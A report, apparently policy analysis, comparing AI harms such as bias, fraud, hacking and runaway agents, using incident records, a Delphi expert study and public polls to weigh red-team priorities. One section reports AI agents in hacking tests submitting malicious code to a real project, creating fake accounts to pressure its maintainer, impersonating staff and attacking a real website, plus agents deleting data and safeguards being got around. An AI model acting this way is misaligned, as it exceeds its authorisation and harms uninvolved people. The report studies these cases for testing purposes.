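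These results measure how well models can hack. The harm also depends on how many attackers get a model without safeguards, how often they use it and how many targets are defended, and no public source has those numbers. The case for testing this ability has become much stronger since 2025, when it rested mostly on forecasts, but the results don't show how many victims to expect, so they can't be compared directly with the harm from bias.

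### When AI agents acted on real systems

In July 2026, during a hacking test run by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards. *Updates on AISI's work* describes "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", though the institute said that no harm resulted.

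According to MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026), Claude was told in one Anthropic evaluation that it had no internet access, although it was connected to the live internet, and a fictional target shared a name with a real website. In late October, agents being evaluated by the testing firm Trajectory Labs attempted exploits on the website of Epoch AI, a research group, and impersonated its staff. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face earlier in the year.

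Mythos 5 attacked just as often when the institute replayed the scenario and told it that the target was a real, unrelated person. So although the models may have thought everything was part of the exercise, that does not seem to fully explain Mythos 5's attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so they may simply have recognised the exercise. In simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than the company's earlier models.

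These cases are closer to small-scale loss of control than to security threats, because no human intended to hurt Epoch AI or the software maintainer. Security engineers are still best equipped to investigate and contain them, so the cases are a better reason to hire security testers than to worry about criminals. They are also a reason to keep testing for loss of control.

Ordinary users have also had accidents with agents, usually because they gave an agent too much access and it made a careless mistake. Atherton's roundup for February to April lists an agent that reportedly deleted a company's production database while working on something else, and another that deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs. The roundup also includes intentional misuse, in which someone reportedly got past Claude's safeguards and used it to help steal data from the Mexican government.

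Safety testers caused several of the best-documented cases, so the list is a poor guide to how often such incidents happen. Testers record in detail what an agent does, and institutes and companies have published accounts when something went wrong. A small business whose agent damages a customer's files does not usually do either. More testing will therefore produce more recorded incidents, at least for a while, even if agents improve.

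### The same questions for each harm

The comparison below uses the same questions for each kind of harm. "No data" means that none of the evidence described here provides even a rough figure.

| Harm | People affected | Severity | Can it be undone? | Trend | Share that testing before release could have caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models that mark people down for their name or dialect | No data | A lost job or opportunity | Partly, if anyone notices | Hidden dialect prejudice grew with model size up to GPT-4; no data since | No data |
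| Biased software for choosing patients | Potentially millions | Missed health care | The software can be fixed, missed care often can't | No data | No data |
| Wrongful arrests after face recognition | More than a dozen known in the US | Up to months in jail | Release and compensation, but not the lost time | No data | No data |
| Fraud with AI-generated voices and video | Over 20,000 alleged victims in one case; no total | Mostly lost money | Sometimes | Rising share of reported incidents; true rate unknown | No data |
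| AI help for a novice making a virus | No data on attempts | Potentially mass deaths | No | No data since mid-2025 | No data |
| Hacking by or with AI | No data | From stolen data to disrupted services | Backups restore files but can't recall leaks | Ability rising fast; no data on attacks | No data |
| Agents exceeding their instructions | No data | So far mostly lost files and intrusions | Often | No data | No data |

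Multiplying the size of an effect by the number of people exposed to it would give an estimate of harm, but both fairness and security researchers lack the second number. Fairness researchers know roughly how much worse a model treats a group and security researchers know what a model can do to a network, but they don't know how many decisions the model makes or how many people are trying to use it for attacks. Employers and software vendors could supply the missing number for hiring by publishing how many applicants their models screen. AI developers could supply part of it for hacking by publishing how many attempts their safeguards block, though this would leave out attackers who use models elsewhere.

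Judged by severity and reversibility, pathogens clearly deserve the most attention. The strongest evidence that many people have already been harmed is for fraud and biased health-care software, and no comparable evidence exists for a virus made with AI's help. Hacking shows the most alarming trend. No harm ranks first on every criterion, so ranking them requires somebody to decide how much each criterion matters.

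### Which harms a test could have caught

The last column matters most for dividing up testers' time because it bears directly on the marginal value of testing, but it is empty in every row. The closest information in the incident records is a timing label, which classifies 958 of the 988 incidents as "post-deployment" and 22 as "pre-deployment". The label records when the risk arose, not whether testing could have caught it. For example, a model that marks down Black applicants in its first week of use already had that fault before deployment.

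Dialect prejudice is probably easy to catch, because a tester needs only the model and pairs of matching texts. The bias in the health-care software would probably have been harder to find before release, because it came from the link between spending and illness and showed up only in patients' records. A red team without those records could have questioned the choice to predict cost but couldn't have measured the damage.

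Fraud is the largest group of malicious incidents and perhaps the one where more testing would help least. The maker of a voice-cloning program already knows that it can clone voices, and another week of red teaming would mostly confirm this. Whether criminals can use the program depends on who gets access and what the company checks. This is one reason even a perfectly accurate count of incidents would be a bad way to divide testing hours.

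Testing is better suited to hacking. The British institute's test showed the developer and the government what the models could do, so both can keep safeguards on and warn likely targets. Testing has also caught dangerous behaviour in agents, although in July it harmed an uninvolved software maintainer in the process. Testers need a properly sealed environment before they test agents.

The incident databases' maintainers could start filling the column without waiting for new laws. Several reviewers could take a random sample of a few hundred entries and judge whether a test available at the time would have exposed each fault, and roughly how many hours the test would have taken. They would often disagree, as the two experts did about severity, and would still miss every harm that never reached the press. But even a rough answer for face recognition, hiring software and runaway agents would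 help a red team decide what to work on next week more than the order of the domains does.

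## How experts and the public rank the risks

No AI harm ranks first on every criterion in incident records and tests. Researchers have instead asked experts to rank the harms, and pollsters have asked the public which worry them most.

### How the Delphi study worked

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Between rounds they see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and can change their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025 and used the 24 risk categories of the MIT repository. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 finished all three rounds.

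For each risk, the experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm to show how likely each level was over the next five years. The scale, which MIT FutureTech has published, defines every level for ten kinds of harm. Three of them show how it works:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Differential treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or noticeable bias |
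| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1m | Clear to systemic discrimination |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1m to $100m | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination |
| 4. Severe | Up to a million deaths | $100m to $10bn | Systemic oppression, up to apartheid-like conditions |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over a million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100bn or more | Systemic oppression at global scale |

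If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts had to use the highest level that applied. The risk's mean severity is the sum of each level's number multiplied by its probability, according to MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*.

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments take no additional measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make realistic and cost-effective efforts.

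### Where security threats and discrimination ranked

The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity, and discrimination for comparison:

| Risk | Mean severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance of catastrophe with mitigations | Experts naming it among their top three concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% | 21.6% |
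| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% | 21.6% or less |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% | 26.8% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% | 23.5% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% | 21.6% or less |
| Unfair discrimination | 3.44 or less | More than 5% | 5% to 10% | 21.6% or less |

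The figures for discrimination are limits inferred from the other results. Discrimination ranked outside the top five for both severity and concern. Even with mitigations, the experts gave all 24 risks more than a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. Discrimination was not among the five that stayed above 10 per cent, so its figure was between 5 and 10 per cent.

The experts expected worse harm from weapons and cyberattacks than from discrimination. They were just as worried about "dangerous capabilities", meaning abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, by accident or because a model pursues its own goals. The two categories overlap, since an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon fits both.

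The ranking supports testing security first, but it includes risks that testing a model can't detect. A red team can check a model for hacking ability or false statements, but questioning a chatbot won't reveal whether companies are racing each other recklessly or whether a few of them are gaining too much power.

### What the average hides

The lead that experts gave security could be quite small. One expert, who works on AI fairness, gave discrimination a 70 per cent chance of causing substantial harm, a 30 per cent chance of causing severe harm and no chance of causing a catastrophe. The mean severity was still 3.3, only 0.19 below the top score.

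Scores can be this close because the step from severe to catastrophic adds as much to a score as the step from negligible to minor. Suppose one risk is certain to cause substantial harm, while another has an even chance of causing negligible or catastrophic harm. Both score exactly 3. By the scale's financial thresholds, however, the expected loss is at most $100 million for the first risk and at least $50 billion for the second, which is at least 500 times as much. Mean severity is therefore a poor measure of expected harm and understates the case for worrying about rare disasters.

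The chance of catastrophe is a better guide to those. Dangerous capabilities and weapons score much higher than false information on that measure, although all three have nearly the same mean severity.

But the 21 per cent chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks includes events that cause $100 billion in losses as well as those that kill a million people. Cybercrime could conceivably cause losses that large without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that in a year.

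Some experts were evidently thinking about money. One argued that realistic measures would struggle to keep losses from discriminatory AI below $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. Another, writing about scams and false information, called $20 billion a year the catastrophic level. The argument for putting pathogens first depends on deaths, but the published averages don't separate the experts who were imagining deaths from those who were thinking about money.

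### Deaths and rights on one scale

This scale measures harms from bias and from security threats in the same unit. It treats institutionalised discrimination as equal to up to 99 casualties, and apartheid-like conditions as equal to up to a million deaths. Few people would accept all of these equivalences. Saeri and colleagues suspect that a permanent authoritarian takeover, which the scale equates with a million deaths, might be closer to 100 million deaths.

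The categories are also vague where it matters most for bias testing. Hiring software that wrongly rejects 2 per cent of a group's applicants across a country could count as "systemic" discrimination, which is rated minor, or "widespread" discrimination, which is rated substantial. Two experts who agree about what the software does could therefore give it different scores. Deaths are easier to categorise, at least at the lower levels.

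The researchers first tested the scale on six experts and adjusted it. They acknowledge that agreeing on a scale would require a separate study, but any scale covering both kinds of harm would have the same difficulty. Someone who thinks the equivalences undervalue rights could reasonably rank discrimination higher without disputing any of the predictions.

### Who rated which risk

Experts rated severity only for risks they claimed to know about, which is sensible because a specialist in lending has little basis for predicting pandemics. The number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, with 84 for weapons and cyberattacks, 100 for unfair discrimination, and 120 for dangerous capabilities. Because the group of experts varied by risk, the ratings for two risks may differ partly because one group is more pessimistic or uses the scale differently.

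The groups overlapped considerably, though. The 272 experts claimed expertise in about eight risks each, for a total of 2,296 claims, so many probably rated both discrimination and weapons. Comparing the two scores among the experts who rated both would be fairer than comparing the overall averages.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how fairness and security specialists rank the risks. The interactive charts on MIT's *Delphi findings* page sort the severity ratings by risk and by domain, but neither the charts nor the paper shows how the two groups differ. The data are public, so other researchers could check. If specialists in discrimination also rated weapons as more severe than discrimination, that would be much stronger evidence than the overall ranking. If each group put its own subject first, the ranking would mainly reflect which specialists took part.

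Recruitment probably influenced that somewhat. The team invited 826 people, mostly conference participants, authors and people recommended by colleagues, and 163 of them (20 per cent) completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their peers do. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes and people who manage AI risk at banks and other large companies. Only nine of those who named an employer worked at a leading AI company, and 79 per cent of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America.

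### Beliefs about a future nobody has observed

The percentages summarise what experts believe, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against. Specialists tend to give extreme events much higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do. Participants in forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI disaster by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent, but their questions were about much larger disasters, such as 800 million deaths, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

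A rough calculation gives another reason for caution. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. These risks aren't independent, since one event could count under several headings, but if they were, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least about 85 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85). The experts did not estimate the combined chance, but this result suggests that their individual estimates are too high, that the threshold for catastrophe is fairly low, or both.

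Saeri and colleagues consider the estimates consistent, to within a factor of ten, with those on forecasting platforms. This supports the view that the risks deserve attention, but the agreement is too loose to determine how to divide testing time, since a tenfold error in the estimated harm from security threats could change which risk should get most of the hours.

The mitigation scenario is the most relevant to what testing could achieve. With mitigations, the experts' mean severity ratings fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points for every risk, so they expected mitigations to help against discrimination roughly as much as against weapons. The estimated chance of catastrophe fell further for some of the leading risks, from 21 to 12 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks. Those risks may be easier to reduce, or their estimates may have fallen further only because they started higher. Each expert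 also had to imagine what the mitigations were. Testing would be only one of them, so the fall doesn't show how much harm more red teaming would prevent.

### What worries the experts most

A separate question avoided the problem of different raters by showing all the experts all 24 risks and letting them choose up to three that concerned them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8 per cent chose them. Centralisation of power followed with 23.5 per cent, then disinformation and influence at scale with 22.1 per cent. Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared reality each had 21.6 per cent.

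If the experts had picked their three risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5 per cent of them. Weapons and cyberattacks got about twice that, so the preference is real, but nearly three-quarters of the experts left them out of their top three. A government can't cite this as evidence that experts broadly agree security comes first.

Some risks also ranked very differently on the two questions. Overreliance on AI was eighth among the experts' concerns but twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may overestimate risks outside their own field, or may care about things the severity scale doesn't measure.

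The way the list divides the harms also affects the rankings. An expert worried about both hacking and engineered viruses could cover them with one choice, while an expert worried about bias had to choose between unfair discrimination and unequal performance, or use two choices. But people worried about attackers could also divide their choices among dangerous capabilities, fraud, disinformation and attacks on AI systems. Adding up the totals for related categories would not correct for this, because one person may have chosen several of them.

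Some experts may have used a category to mean something other than its label. One listed the category for weapons and cyberattacks but gave phishing, cloned voices and deepfake messages as examples. Most of those sound like fraud, which has its own category.

### What the public worries about

Many polls can't be used to rank the harms because their main question doesn't name any. Someone worried about a biased landlord and someone worried about a pandemic would give the same answer to a general question. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 80 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, based on a survey that June, reports growing concern about AI in daily life and about lost jobs.

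Other pollsters mention only one side of the dispute. In a June 2026 question about government testing of advanced models, AIPI (2026) told people that the tests "would focus on national security risks", such as cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. This fairly described what the US government was doing. But the question didn't mention tests for discrimination, so a person's agreement shows only that they support security tests, not that they prefer them.

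A better comparison comes from YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, which covers discrimination, extremism, surveillance and human extinction in one survey. It is about technology in general, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. The shares who were concerned were:

| Possible effect of technology | All Americans | Democrats | Republicans |
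|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 84% | | |
| Government surveillance | 76% | | |
| Radicalisation and extremism | 75% | | |
| Discrimination | | 70% | 44% |
| The end of the human race | | 46% | 37% |

In both parties, more people were concerned about discrimination than about extinction. But extremism worried 75 per cent of all Americans, more than the share of Democrats who were concerned about discrimination. Extremism therefore ranks above discrimination overall, unless independents worry about discrimination even more than Democrats do. The same responses would put discrimination above or below security and catastrophic risks, depending on whether a pollster uses extinction or extremism to represent them.

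Clearer Thinking asked specifically about AI and had one sample rate 16 concerns. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control rated clearly highest, and the other concerns, including inequality and discrimination, were close together. Scams are a security threat, so security arguably leads here too, though scams are a much more ordinary crime than the attacks governments test for.

The two surveys differ on how much politics affects concern. YouGov found a gap of 26 percentage points between Democrats and Republicans on discrimination. In the other survey, conservatives were only slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination, and politics had no significant effect on concern about AI overall. The subject may explain the difference, since people with strong views about social media may have none about biased AI. A poll's ranking of discrimination will depend partly on the political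 mix of its sample.

"Present harm" is too broad a label for polling as well. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, argues that people respond more to concrete, nearby harms than to talk of extinction. Its examples are lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, so an organisation could campaign on all of them without mentioning discrimination. The researchers wanted to find out how to mobilise the public, not what safety tests should look for.

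### Whether talk of extinction distracts the public

Fairness researchers have long argued that warnings of extinction distract people from harms such as bias. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They randomly assigned participants to read five news headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

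Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how great their impact would be. The "immediate" harms included bias, misinformation and job losses. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after a correction for the many hypotheses tested, and a dash means that the paper gives no result:

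| Rating | February 2024, 3,000 Americans | May 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | June 2024, 4,800 Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

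The headlines clearly had an effect, because people who read them thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. If those people had become less worried about present harms, most of the other numbers should be negative, but only one is. In February, warnings about extinction even made people think AI more capable of causing immediate harm, which fits the suggestion by Swoboda's team that one worry about AI can increase another. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

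The exception deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests. In May, readers of the existential headlines expected immediate harms to have a smaller impact, by 0.42 points out of ten, which is close to what the distraction argument predicts. After correction, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual limit of 0.05.

The larger June experiment didn't reproduce the drop. Its figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely for that sample. Differences between the experiments might explain the conflicting results. Half of the May participants were British, and each May participant rated one randomly chosen statement of each type, while those in June rated them all. Together, the experiments are good evidence against a large, consistent distraction effect on American readers, but they don't rule out a small effect or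 one that varies by country.

Some readers have drawn stronger conclusions. A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, cites the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

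The experiments measured what people thought shortly after reading five headlines. Years of warnings from famous scientists and company executives might have a different effect, and so might warnings aimed at officials instead of the public. The results also group immediate harms together, so concern about bias could have fallen while concern about jobs rose.

Hoes and Gilardi showed that worrying more about one harm doesn't have to mean worrying less about another, which answers the distraction argument as a claim about public opinion. The most important limitation is that participants could give every harm a ten, while testers' hours and donors' grants are limited. Testing the argument about money and staff would require a different experiment, in which officials or research managers read the same headlines and then divide a fixed budget.

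Public concern doesn't directly determine government priorities. Misinformation ranked first in YouGov's survey and in the top three in Clearer Thinking's, and the experts rated it one of the five most severe risks. The Trump administration still wanted it removed from NIST's risk framework.
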